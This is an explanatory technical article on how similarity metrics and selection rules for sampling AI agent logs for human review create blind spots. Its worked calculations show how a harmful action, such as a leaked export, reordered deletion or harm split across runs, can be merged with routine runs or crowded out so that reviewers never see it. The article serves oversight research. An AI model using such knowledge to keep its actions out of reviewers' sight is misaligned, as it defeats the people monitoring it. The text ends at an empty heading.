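# Blind spots created by the similarity metric used to choose what overseers review

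## How a similarity metric decides what a reviewer reads

A similarity metric is a rule that assigns a number to how alike two items are. Search engines use such metrics to drop duplicate web pages, and AI developers use them to clean training data. People also use them to oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that work through tasks on their own by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents produce far more output than anyone can read, so software picks a small part of it for human review, often by measuring how alike the outputs are and choosing a varied selection. The metric then determines which differences affect the selection. If a dangerous act differs from routine work only in ways that barely change the number, it may fall into a blind spot and never reach a reviewer.

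Agents can produce far more trajectories than reviewers can read. A trajectory is the full log of one agent run: its messages, its tool calls and the results they returned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles and produced 6,390 trajectories, many as long as a novel. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?*, a 2025 advice page for developers, suggests aiming to review at least 100 fresh trajectories in each cycle of two to four weeks. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) also allotted 100 trajectories to each sampling method they compared. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, one researcher annotated 200 trajectories and a second checked the annotations. Reviewers who read 100 of the Institute's 6,390 trajectories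 would cover about 1.6% of them.

### From log to reviewer

Before a person reads any of an agent's log, software turns the log into a representation, the similarity metric compares representations, and a selection rule uses the comparisons to pick items for the reviewer. A difference between logs that is lost at one step cannot affect the later steps.

Some of the loss happens when analysts clean the logs, which they do before anything else. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) began with 345,667 trajectories and kept 213,796 as eligible. Nearly half of the removed runs came from models outside the study, but the filters also removed 2,162 runs with several agents and about 43,000 runs with too few steps. These exclusions are sensible for research on behavioural traits, but in an oversight system the same filters would hide any harm that an agent did in three steps. In the worked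 example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) dropped empty and incomplete runs. This is ordinary practice, but a run can be incomplete because the agent broke something.

Converting a trajectory into a representation loses more information. Trajectories are often too long for a model to process whole, so *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) fits each one into a fixed number of characters, trying to keep the evidence of failure and cutting text without regard to its content only as a last resort. *ACC* (2026), a method for building training data from trajectories, took a cruder shortcut when it used a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to check whether training questions overlapped with test questions. That model processes at most 256 tokens (word pieces), so text beyond that limit doesn't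 affect the result. This matters little for short questions, but if someone used the model on whole trajectories, two runs that began with the same 256 tokens of instructions would get the same representation, whatever the agents did afterwards.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a review tool that splits trajectories into single actions and has a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt tells the model to leave out file paths, library names and the content of successful output, so that two agents searching for a function in different codebases will be placed close together. Without this instruction, actions tend to group by project. But "read lines from a source file" could describe an agent reading the code it has to fix or one reading a configuration file full of passwords. The reviewer can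 still open the raw action, but the path and contents no longer affect where the action is placed or how soon it comes up for review.

Reviewers also miss problems in the items they are shown. Chen and colleagues had three expert annotators judge whether a developer could learn something from each of the same 300 trajectories, and individual annotators answered "yes" for between 57% and 74% of them. Their agreement was 0.477, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The annotators were judging usefulness rather than harm, so the figure does not carry over directly to spotting harm.

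### Three measures of likeness

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, *kitten* becomes *sitting* in three edits. The symbols can be characters, words or whole tool calls, and in the standard version every edit counts equally, regardless of how much it changes the meaning.

Computing edit distance means comparing entire texts pair by pair, which is too slow for very large collections. In 1997 Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, proposed a cheaper measure based on *set overlap*. He cut each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of w consecutive words, and defined the resemblance of documents A and B as the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

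r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

This ratio is also called Jaccard similarity. Broder's example compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The resemblance is 60% with single words as shingles, 50% with pairs, and about 43% with triples.

*MinHash* makes the measure fast to compute. Software puts all possible shingles in one random order and finds the first one that appears in either document. Each of the documents' shingles is equally likely to be first, so the chance that this shingle belongs to both documents equals their resemblance. A small sample of the earliest shingles from each document is enough to estimate the resemblance without going back to the texts, and Broder thought a sample of 100 reasonable and 200 more than enough. Beforehand, a parser strips out formatting, punctuation, capitals and whatever else, in his words, "we chose to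 ignore", so documents that differ only in those respects become identical.

An *embedding* is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model computes from a text. Texts that the model treats as similar get vectors that lie close together. The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular; for (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings are much longer. The small model in *ACC* outputs 384 numbers per text, and the one Zhong and colleagues used by default outputs 3,072. With edit distance or shingles, anyone can work out on paper which changes will affect the score, but an embedding model learns from data which texts to place close together, and the only way to find out which ones it does is to test it.

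These measures make different errors. *DecomposeRL* (2026) removed duplicate claims from a dataset with MinHash, which caught near-copies but missed paraphrases, so its pipeline has a second pass with embeddings. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of image descriptions, used embeddings instead of MinHash to avoid the opposite error. Its texts often shared a template and differed in one critical detail, so MinHash might have discarded descriptions that meant different things. Agent logs are prone to both errors, since tool calls follow rigid templates while an agent's commentary can word the same thing in many ways. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few cases, then found clear refusals that contained none of those words.

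Someone also has to choose a similarity threshold, and the thresholds in use seem to be based more on habit than measurement. *Fine-T2I* treated texts as duplicates above a cosine similarity of 0.8, while *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) grouped them above 0.85. Both used all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The semiconductor study states that its threshold did not come from a formal sensitivity analysis, and that a lower one risks "conflating genuinely distinct items".

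### Selection rules

The simplest rule, *uniform random sampling*, does not use similarity. It gives each of N items the same chance, n/N, of being among the n that are reviewed.

*One item per cluster* groups similar items and shows the reviewer a representative of each group. *YourBench* (2025), a tool for generating test questions, uses embeddings to group questions whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. It keeps one question from each group (for instance the most central), along with the unusual questions that belong to no group, and gives each representative a weight proportional to the size of its group. In a review system, a reviewer could learn from such a weight that the run on the screen represents 500 similar runs, but not that one of the 500 was different.

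*Near-duplicate removal* drops items that are too similar to an item already kept. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline for preparing training text that links any two documents with an estimated resemblance of at least 0.8, treats every chain of linked documents as one cluster, and keeps one document per cluster. Broder pointed out that resemblance is not transitive. Consecutive drafts of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1. The pipeline can therefore remove a document at one end of a chain even though it does not much resemble the one kept. For the language model *Olmo 3* (2025), developers removed 24% of their input documents at the MinHash stage, which left 9.8 billion.

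*Farthest-point sampling*, the simplest form of diversity-based selection, starts from one item and repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything already chosen. This spreads a small review budget widely. *Outlier ranking* sorts items by how isolated they are, for example by the distance to their nearest neighbours, and reviewers read the most isolated first. Outlier ranking can miss a tight group of fifty strange runs because each has close neighbours, but farthest-point sampling will probably pick one of them.

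*Comparison between groups* looks for behaviour that is common in one set of runs and uncommon in others. Zhong and colleagues' tool places every action on a two-dimensional map, estimates how densely each group of runs fills each region, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (average of f at x over the other groups)

Here f_g(x) is the density of group g at point x. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. The tool sets the reading order by multiplying a weight based on this difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, so it combines group comparison with farthest-point sampling. The paper acknowledges that the signal weakens when a misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and that behaviour an agent shows in only a single run may not form a visible cluster.

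This kind of selection is already used on agents. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) embeds the trajectories of coding agents to choose a representative subset of test tasks. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), a guide for practitioners, compares five ways to pick trajectories from live systems. A small random batch can miss rare cases. The result of clustering depends on the features and the clustering method. Extreme values, such as a very slow run, may have nothing to do with quality. A classifier that flags likely failures favours the kinds of problems it can already detect, and user complaints leave out whatever users do not report. The guide does not measure these limits, but each follows from how the method works.

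### Merging and crowding out

An item's inclusion probability is the chance that a given rule picks it for review. When the budget is fixed at n items, the inclusion probabilities add up to n, so a rule that raises the chance for some items must lower it for others. That is the purpose of having a rule, and it usually does no harm. A blind spot is a kind of behaviour whose chance of review falls much lower than it would be under uniform random sampling with the same budget. Blind spots can be especially persistent under farthest-point sampling because, once the starting item is fixed (and barring ties), every item's inclusion probability is either 0 or 1, and rerunning the selection on the same data will leave out the same items.

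A harmful item can end up in a blind spot in two ways. One is *merging*, where the item sits close to harmless items and one of them is reviewed in its place. Suppose that 500 of the 6,390 runs end with an agent deleting its own temporary files, and one more ends with an agent deleting somebody else's. The commands differ by a few characters, and the summaries may be identical. If the rule picks one run at random from this cluster of 501, the bad run has a 0.2% chance of review, about an eighth of its chance under uniform sampling. If the rule always picks the most central run, the chance is probably zero.

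The other is *crowding out*, where harmless oddities fill the places available for review. Suppose the pool also contains 150 runs with garbled output, crashed tools or a user writing in an unusual language, each far from the others. Farthest-point sampling could fill all 100 places with them. The reviewer would then miss the harmful run even if the metric had placed it well away from normal work, because the selected runs were even more unusual. Zhong and colleagues saw signs of this in their tests, where choosing by distance alone sometimes took longer to reach a problem than reading in random order.

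A finer metric, or a stricter threshold for calling two items the same, merges fewer items but leaves more that count as distinct and compete for the same review places. A coarser metric frees up places by merging more. Only a larger review budget, or outside knowledge of which differences matter, helps with both the merging and the competition for places.

### The uniform baseline

Because the definition of a blind spot refers to uniform sampling, it helps to know what uniform sampling achieves. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of items, a single random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

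1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of trajectories, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 63% chance of seeing it. The *rank to first hit* is the number of items a reviewer reads up to and including the first confirmed problem. In random order, it averages about 1/p, where p is the fraction of items with the problem. This matches a result from Zhong and colleagues, who had a test set in which 1.1% of actions were misbehaviour and random order reached the first one at rank 91 on average.

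| Frequency of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 100 draws | Chance in 300 draws | Expected rank to first hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 20 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% | 1,000 |

Reviewers do not read the same item twice, so their chances are slightly better than the formula gives. But they can miss a problem in an item they read, and if they recognise it only 70% of the time, the 63% chance drops to about 50%. The chance also depends on whether they review whole trajectories or individual actions, since a behaviour that turns up in 1% of trajectories may account for a far smaller share of actions.

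These odds are poor for rare behaviour, which is why people use similarity metrics. But the chance depends on how common the behaviour is among the logged runs, not on any metric or representation, so the formula applies equally to a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random trajectories in every batch to catch failures that the current signals do not describe. The protection is modest. If 30 of 100 places are reserved for random draws, a behaviour found in 1% of runs has about a one-in-four chance of appearing among those 30.

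## Worked calculations of what edit distance, hashing and embeddings ignore

Whether a harmful run is merged with a routine one depends on how close they are under the metric, which for many metrics can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent tidies up a company's customer records in a trajectory of 2,000 tokens. A second trajectory is identical except for one 10-token command, which copies the records to a public website instead of the company's archive. Anyone comparing the two commands would recognize the harmful one. The calculations below show how much this difference affects each metric. They are illustrations rather than measurements, and they assume tidier logs than real agents produce.

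### Edit distance

At most ten substitutions turn the first log into the second. Raw edit distance grows with the length of the texts, so analysts usually scale it. *CostBench* (2025), a test of how well agents plan, divides by the length of the longer sequence:

normalised edit distance = edit distance(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

The result runs from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common. For the two logs it is at most 10/2,000, or 0.005, and it is lower if the commands share a word. Changing ten tokens to correct a spelling mistake would give the same result.

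Now suppose a third run issues the same commands as the first, but the agent explains its work differently, changing 400 tokens of commentary. The distance can reach 400/2,000, or 0.2, which is 40 times the leak's distance from the routine run. A rule that sends the most distant runs to reviewers would then pick this harmless rewording first.

Developers can avoid this by comparing whole tool calls instead of tokens, which leaves out the commentary. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit that simulates users to test agents, compares runs by the edit distance between their tool names and arguments. If the 2,000 tokens consist of 200 calls of 10 tokens each, the leak changes one call in 200 and the distance is again 0.005. The distance also depends on the weight given to each kind of edit. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, counts a different tool as 1 but the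 same tool with different arguments as 0.5. If the leak uses the ordinary copying tool with a different destination, its distance falls to 0.0025, the same as for a call that only writes a date in another format.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, compare only the sequences of tool names, which would put the leak at a distance of 0. Their aim is to build varied test tasks, and they fill in the arguments later, so the omission does no harm there. They also found that plain edit distance grouped sequences "that differ in semantically important ways", so they set a weight for each type of edit by hand. Swapping two tools with similar functions adds 0.33 to the distance. Swapping two less similar tools adds 0.66 if both read data or both write it, and 1 if one reads and the other writes. An insertion or deletion also adds 1. In the examples they inspected, the resulting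 clusters made more sense. But under these weights, an agent that cancels a reservation instead of modifying it is 0.66 from the routine run, while an agent that makes one extra lookup is 1 away. A developer could give harmful substitutions the largest weights, but only for harms they already have in mind.

### Overlapping windows and MinHash

Broder's resemblance, the set-overlap measure described earlier, gives a similar result. With shingles of 5 tokens, a 2,000-token log contains 2,000 − 5 + 1 = 1,996 windows. A window changes if it includes any of the 10 replaced tokens. The earliest such window starts four tokens before the command and the latest starts at its last token, so 14 windows change. If no window occurs twice, the logs share 1,982 windows, and each has 14 of its own:

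1,982 / (1,982 + 14 + 14) = 1,982 / 2,010 ≈ 0.986

Agent logs often contain repeated text, which can raise or lower the resemblance. If the log had only 998 distinct windows, the same 14 changes would lower the resemblance to about 0.972. If parts of the harmful command also appeared elsewhere in the log, fewer of the command's windows would be new and the resemblance would rise.

A million documents form about half a trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so software for removing near-duplicates uses a shortcut called *banding*, which *Finding Similar Items* (Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, 2014) explains. The software gives each document a signature of, say, 100 MinHash values, each computed with a different random order of the shingles. Two documents with resemblance s agree on any one value with probability s. The software divides the signature into b bands of r values and compares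 two documents further only if they agree on every value in at least one band.

1. The two signatures agree on all r values of a given band with probability s^r.
2. They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
3. They disagree somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. They agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The probability that the software compares two logs follows an S-shaped curve as their resemblance rises. For 20 bands of 5 values, *Finding Similar Items* lists a probability of 0.186 at a resemblance of 0.4, 0.802 at 0.6 and 0.9996 at 0.8. For the routine run and the leak, s^r is 0.986^5, or about 0.932, so a given band fails to match with probability 0.068. All 20 bands fail with probability 0.068^20, roughly 4 in 10^24. The software is therefore practically certain to compare the pair, and it will find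 that about 98 or 99 of the 100 values agree. With a threshold of 0.8, it drops one of the two logs as a duplicate, without regard to which is harmful. If it keeps whichever log came first, and that was the routine run, the leak's log is removed before anyone chooses what to review.

A single altered passage would have to be at least 218 tokens long, more than a tenth of the log, to bring the resemblance below the threshold of 0.8. Small scattered changes have a much larger effect for their length because, as Broder pointed out, changing one token alters every shingle that contains it. Suppose two runs are identical except for a one-token timestamp every 40 tokens. The 50 timestamps alter 250 shingles, and the resemblance drops to 1,746/2,246, or about 0.78. The software would keep both of these harmless runs but discard the leak as a copy.

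Wider windows do not solve this. The leak's resemblance would fall below 0.8 only with windows of more than 192 tokens. Every window would then contain a timestamp, so the two harmless runs would have a resemblance of 0. Masking the timestamps helps, but only if someone has noticed them and knows that they do not matter.

*Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) tested shingling on 1.6 billion web pages and found a case close to the 2,000-token example. A human evaluator checked 1,910 of the pairs that the method matched and judged 38% to be true near-duplicates, 53% wrong and the rest undecided. Two databases caused many of the errors. One, on the history of Herefordshire, had pages of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens that differed in about 20 consecutive tokens, which were the actual content. The evaluator rated every checked pair from these two databases as wrong.

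MinHash can match two long pages even when a short passage differs. Henzinger used windows of 8 tokens and combined 84 MinHash values into six groups of 14, and two pages matched if at least two groups agreed. If two 1,500-token pages differ only in 20 consecutive tokens, and no windows repeat, their resemblance (the share of their distinct windows that appear in both) is 0.964. Each group then agrees with probability 0.964^14, or about 0.60, so the pages have a 96% chance of matching.

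Set overlap also ignores how often something happens. Once a passage has appeared twice in a row, a third copy adds no new windows, so a log in which an agent issues the same refund 1,000 times has the same shingles as one in which it does so twice. Among the pairs the evaluator checked, Henzinger found 17 that differed by more than 200 tokens, none of them true near-duplicates. Most had a block of repeated text on one page that was missing from the other. Broder offered a version that numbers each occurrence of a shingle to keep the counts, but found the version without counts faster in practice. Edit distance does count repeats, since 998 extra refunds add 998 insertions.

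### SimHash

SimHash, which Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, introduced, compresses a vector into a short string of bits. For text, the vector can simply count how often each token appears. To produce one bit, software picks a random direction and records 1 if the vector points to that side of the space and 0 if it points away. Two vectors get different bits only when the random dividing plane falls between them. If the angle between them is θ, in radians, this happens with probability θ/π, so

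P(same bit) = 1 − θ/π

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the same angle. In *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007) used 64-bit fingerprints on 8 billion pages and chose to treat two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most 3 bits.

If every token in the 2,000-token log occurs once, the routine run and the leak have a cosine similarity of 1,990/2,000, or 0.995. The angle between them is about 0.1 radians, so each bit differs with probability 0.032 and an average of 2 of the 64 bits differ. The chance that at most 3 differ is about 85%. Repetition raises this chance because frequent tokens dominate the vector. In a log of 200 different tokens, each appearing ten times, replacing one occurrence of each of 10 tokens with a different new token changes only 0.6 bits on average, and at most 3 bits differ more than 99% of the time.

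Manku and colleagues reasoned that near-duplicate pages differ in details such as advertisements, counters and timestamps, which "are irrelevant for web search". That is a fair assumption for a search engine, but in an agent's log, a single changed number may be the amount of a payment or the account that received it.

A longer fingerprint with a stricter limit separates more pairs. Henzinger also tested SimHash with 384 bits and a limit of about 12 differing bits. It matched only three of the sampled pairs from the two troublesome databases. This too fits the formula, since changing 20 tokens out of 1,500 flips about 20 bits, which is over the limit. The leak in the 2,000-token log would flip about 12, so these settings would match it roughly half the time. But this version of SimHash counts single tokens, so two logs with the same tokens in a different order always get the same fingerprint.

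### Averaged embeddings

A common way to represent a long run is to embed each step separately and average the vectors. Averaging limits the effect of any one step, however far apart the embedding model places the two commands. For T steps with vectors e₁ to e_T, the average is

m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

If only step k changes, from e_k to e′_k, every other term stays the same and the average moves by

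m′ − m = (e′_k − e_k) / T

If one step in a run of 200 changes, the average of the step embeddings moves by 1/200 of that step's change. Embedding models often produce vectors of length 1, and two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the average shifts by at most 0.01. If the average has a length of 0.5, the cosine similarity between the two runs is then at least 0.9998. Even if all the steps are unrelated, with perpendicular vectors, the similarity is 199/200, or 0.995. Both values are far above the thresholds of 0.8 to 0.9 that developers use to flag duplicates.

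Ordinary variation can easily hide a shift of this size. If two harmless runs differ in 20 unrelated steps, their averages are about √20, or 4.5, times as far apart as if only one step had changed. One remedy is to represent a run by its most extreme step. He, Wang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, where they had a language model score runs for departures from the task the user had authorised.

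Another remedy is to score every step separately. *TripletAD* (2026) does this to find a single error that researchers had inserted into an otherwise correct run. Once the embeddings exist, scoring a step takes 0.17 milliseconds on one processor thread, so computing time is no reason to average the steps. The method needs some labelled examples of errors to learn from. Review systems that score steps also have many more items to rank. With 200 steps in each run, the 6,390 hacking runs described earlier would become almost 1.3 million steps, including many odd but harmless steps that could crowd out the harmful ones.

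### Order

An agent that backs up a folder and then deletes it has done routine maintenance, but one that deletes the folder before making the backup has destroyed the data. If each step has the same text in both runs, the average of the step embeddings is identical, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms.

In practice the text might differ, since a tool that backs up an empty folder may print a warning. The warning can affect the comparison only if the software keeps it. The pipeline in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* embeds each action together with its result. It first deletes words that reveal the outcome, such as "passed" and "exit code 0", and replaces random identifiers and temporary paths with placeholders. This is meant to stop runs from grouping by success or by project, which makes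 sense for choosing test tasks. In a review system, the same cleaning could remove the only sign that a backup had failed.

The study acknowledges that an average cannot distinguish runs that differ only in the order of events. It therefore also records the standard deviation of the step vectors and the vectors of the first, middle and last steps. Together with the average, these make 3,840 numbers per run. But the standard deviation does not depend on order either, and in a 200-step run the three extra vectors come from steps 0, 100 and 199. Swapping steps 60 and 61 therefore leaves all 3,840 numbers unchanged. The study also describes a representation that preserves order by keeping the whole sequence of step vectors.

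Edit distance over steps counts the swap as two edits. In a run with only those two steps, the normalised distance is 2/2, the maximum. In a run of 200 steps it is 2/200, or 0.01, so the metric detects the swap but gives it little weight.

Set overlap depends on the width of the windows. Broder gave the example of (a, c, a, b, a) and (a, b, a, c, a), which contain exactly the same pairs of neighbours and so have a resemblance of 100% for windows of two. Agents easily produce such sequences because they often check the state of things between actions. If a stands for listing a folder's contents, c for backing it up and b for deleting it, then "list, back up, list, delete, list" and "list, delete, list, back up, list" count as identical. With windows of three, the resemblance falls to 50%.

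Dividing by the length of the longer sequence can also violate the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Some clustering methods and coverage guarantees rely on this rule. The two orders, "back up, delete" and "delete, back up", are at distance 1. But each is one insertion away from the three-step run "back up, delete, back up", a distance of 1/3, so going through that run gives a total of only 2/3.

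Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022), in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, proved that an older way of normalising obeys the rule when all edits cost the same. This method divides the total cost of the edits by the number of operations, including unchanged symbols, and uses the sequence of operations with the lowest ratio. With this method, the two orders are 2/3 apart and the shortcut disappears. The proof does not extend to weighted costs in general, so a developer who weights some edits more heavily may lose the guarantee.

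### Summaries and two-dimensional maps

The summaries in Zhong and colleagues' tool leave out file paths. A summary of this kind could describe both the routine run and the leak as "copied the customer records to another location". Any metric that compares the two summaries would then give a distance of 0, because their text is identical.

A summary can also make the difference between runs larger. If it is 20 tokens long and two of them name the destination, the normalised edit distance rises from 0.005 to 0.1. This helps only if the summary includes the detail that matters, and whoever writes the summariser's instructions has to decide what to include before knowing what the harm will be. A language model may also describe the same action in different words each time, which adds harmless differences.

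Projecting embeddings onto a two-dimensional map also loses information. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, but in a space of 3,072 dimensions, 3,073 points can. A map of four equally different runs must therefore distort some of the distances between them.

*Principal component analysis*, a common linear method, keeps the directions along which the items vary most. Suppose half of the 6,390 runs use one phrasing and half use another, and that this puts the two groups 0.1 apart in one direction. The variance along that direction is 0.0025. Suppose also that a single harmful run lies one unit away from all the others in a second direction. Because only one run differs, the variance there is about 1/6,390, or 0.00016. The method favors the phrasing direction, where the variance is about 16 times larger, although the harmful run is ten times as far from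 the other runs as the two phrasing groups are from each other. If two such trivial differences take up both axes of the map, the harmful run appears among the other runs.

This is a reason to use maps for viewing but measure in the original space. He and colleagues plotted their runs in two dimensions but calculated detection rates from the three scores used to make the plot.

### Metrics against kinds of harm

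Some harm does not show up in any comparison of two logs. Suppose 20 runs each send out a twentieth of the customer list. Each run differs from routine work by one argument, and no pairwise score adds the parts together. Near-duplicate removal would probably keep only one of the 20, and a reviewer who read it would see a small export. Uniform sampling does little better, because a reviewer who reads 100 runs chosen at random from 6,390 has about a 4% chance of getting two or more of the 20. The same can happen within one run, where He and colleagues describe agents drifting from the task their user authorised although each step looks reasonable.

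A command can also do harm that the log doesn't show. An agent might delete a folder called "temp" in two runs, where the folder holds scratch files in one run and is a link to live data in the other. If the tool prints nothing in either case, the logs are identical, and so are any representations computed from them.

The table gives illustrative values for a 2,000-token log with 200 steps of 10 tokens each, in which every token occurs once and every step vector has length 1. A value of 0 means no measured difference for edit distance, SimHash and averaged embeddings, while for Jaccard similarity that value is 1.

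| Kind of harm | Normalised edit distance over tokens | Jaccard similarity, 5-token windows | SimHash bits that differ, out of 64 (average) | Shift in averaged step embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered argument (one token) | 0.0005 | 0.995 | 0.6 | At most 0.01 |
| Wrong order (two neighbouring steps swapped) | At most 0.01 | 0.988 | 0 | 0 |
| Negation (one "not" added) | 0.0005 | 0.996 | 0.5 | At most 0.01 |
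| Harm spread over 20 trajectories (one argument in each) | 0.0005 for each run | 0.995 for each run | 0.6 for each run | At most 0.01 for each run |
| Harm in a result, with identical wording in the log | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

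## Coverage guarantees and the assumption they rest on

The calculations above show that a harmful run can lie very close to a routine one. The main theoretical argument for diversity-based selection, however, depends on nearby runs being about equally harmful. If they are, and every run is near one that somebody has read, then reading the chosen runs reveals something about all the others.

The second condition has a standard mathematical form. Let h(x) be the harm in run x, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. Harm satisfies a *Lipschitz condition* with constant λ if, for every pair of runs x and y,

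|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ λ · d(x, y)

where d is the distance under the metric. The constant λ works like a speed limit on how fast harm can change with distance. Let r be the covering radius, the largest distance from any run to its nearest reviewed run. If reviewers find no harm in the runs they read, no unread run can have harm above λr. With λ = 2 and r = 0.1, the limit is 0.2. Uniform sampling offers only a probability of seeing a behaviour, which is low for rare ones, while this argument sets a limit for every single run.

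### The core-set theorem

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a version of this argument for *active learning*, where software chooses which images people should label so that a classifier trained on those labels also does well on the rest. A *core-set* is a small subset that can stand in for the whole pool in this way. For a pool of N images in C classes, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

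|average loss on the pool − average loss on the labelled images| ≤ r(λ_loss + λ_class · L · C) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2N)

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is about an image, and L is its largest possible value. λ_loss limits how fast the loss changes from one image to another, and λ_class does the same for the probability of each class. The theorem also assumes that the classifier has zero loss on every labelled image.

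The proof compares each unlabelled image with a labelled image that is within distance r and has zero loss. Moving from the labelled image to the unlabelled one raises the loss by at most r · λ_loss. The probability of each class can also shift by up to r · λ_class. With C classes and a loss of up to L for each, this shift adds at most r · λ_class · L · C. The square-root term accounts for randomness in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows.

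An extra labelled image improves the bound only by reducing the covering radius, so Sener and Savarese chose images to make the radius small. They measured distance in the last layer of the network they were training. In their image classification tests, the method was more accurate than random choice and every other method they tried, but later comparisons have been less favourable.

A review team does something similar to training a classifier when it assumes that unread runs resemble the ones it has read. The zero-loss condition then means that reviewers correctly judge every run they read, which is optimistic. The theorem also bounds only the average loss. If loss ranges from 0 to 1, one misjudged run in a pool of 6,390 adds at most 1/6,390, or 0.00016, to that average. At 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is 0.015, about a hundred times as much, so the bound could hold while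 a catastrophic run went unread.

One version of Sener and Savarese's method also allows up to 1 in 10,000 unlabelled images to remain uncovered, so that outliers do not determine the result. This is sensible when training a classifier, but in a pool of a million logs it could leave up to 100 uncovered, probably the most isolated ones.

### Why greedy selection comes close to the best radius

Finding the selection with the smallest possible radius is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Farthest-point sampling is fast, and its radius is never more than twice the best one. Mount (2025), in *k-Center Clustering and Gonzalez's Algorithm*, and Wilson (2026), in *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers*, both give a proof, which goes like this:

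1. Choose k items by farthest-point sampling. Let r be the covering radius, and let x be an item at distance r from its nearest chosen item.
2. The rule always took the farthest item and never took x, so every item it took was at least r away from those chosen before it. Together with x, this makes k + 1 items that are all at least r apart.
3. Now take the best possible selection of k items, with radius R. Every item in the pool lies within R of one of them, so at least two of the k + 1 items must lie within R of the same one.
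4. By the triangle inequality, those two items are at most 2R apart. They are also at least r apart, so r ≤ 2R.

In Mount's example, points fill a line from 0 to 12 and the rule may choose three. Choosing 2, 6 and 10 leaves no point more than 2 away. Farthest-point sampling that starts at 0 then chooses 12 and 6, which leaves some points 3 away, so its radius is 1.5 times the smallest possible. Wilson shows the factor can reach 2. With points at 0, 1 and 2 and only one choice, starting at 0 gives a radius of 2, while choosing 1 gives a radius of 1.

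The last step of the proof uses the triangle inequality, so the guarantee can fail for distances that violate it, such as edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, or 1 − cosine similarity. But Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, notes that √(2(1 − cosine similarity)) satisfies the inequality, and that farthest-point sampling makes the same choices with either cosine-based distance.

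Removing near-duplicates before sampling can increase the radius by only a limited amount. Wilson proved that if every removed item lies within δ of a kept one, farthest-point sampling on the kept items has a radius of at most 2R + δ. On a dataset of five million points, keeping about 2% made the sampling more than 50 times faster and increased the radius by 3% to 7%. The proof does not cover the pipelines described earlier that keep one document per chain of near-duplicates.

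### Harm that switches on between near neighbours

The factor of two applies only to distances. The limit on harm also depends on λ, which can be very large. In the 2,000-token example, the leak was at most 0.005 from the routine run in normalised edit distance. If the routine run has harm 0 and the leak has harm 1, λ must be at least 1/0.005, or 200. The limit λr is then below 1, the worst possible harm, only if r is below 0.005, so reviewers would need to have read a run within ten token edits of every run in the pool. Harmless rewording alone moved a run by 0.2, so they might have to read nearly everything. If two runs with different harms have the same representation, as can happen with averaged embeddings when the runs differ only in the order of two steps, their distance is 0 and no value of λ is large enough.

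Reviewers also cannot learn λ from the runs they read. Farthest-point sampling chooses runs at least r apart, so it leaves out the close pairs that could show harm changing faster than 1/r. With a radius of 0.2, the fastest change reviewers could see is 5, even if the true constant is 200.

The Lipschitz condition is more plausible for harm that builds up over many steps. If an agent is rude to a customer throughout a long conversation, a run that differs by ten tokens is probably about as rude.

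### Items with no chance of review

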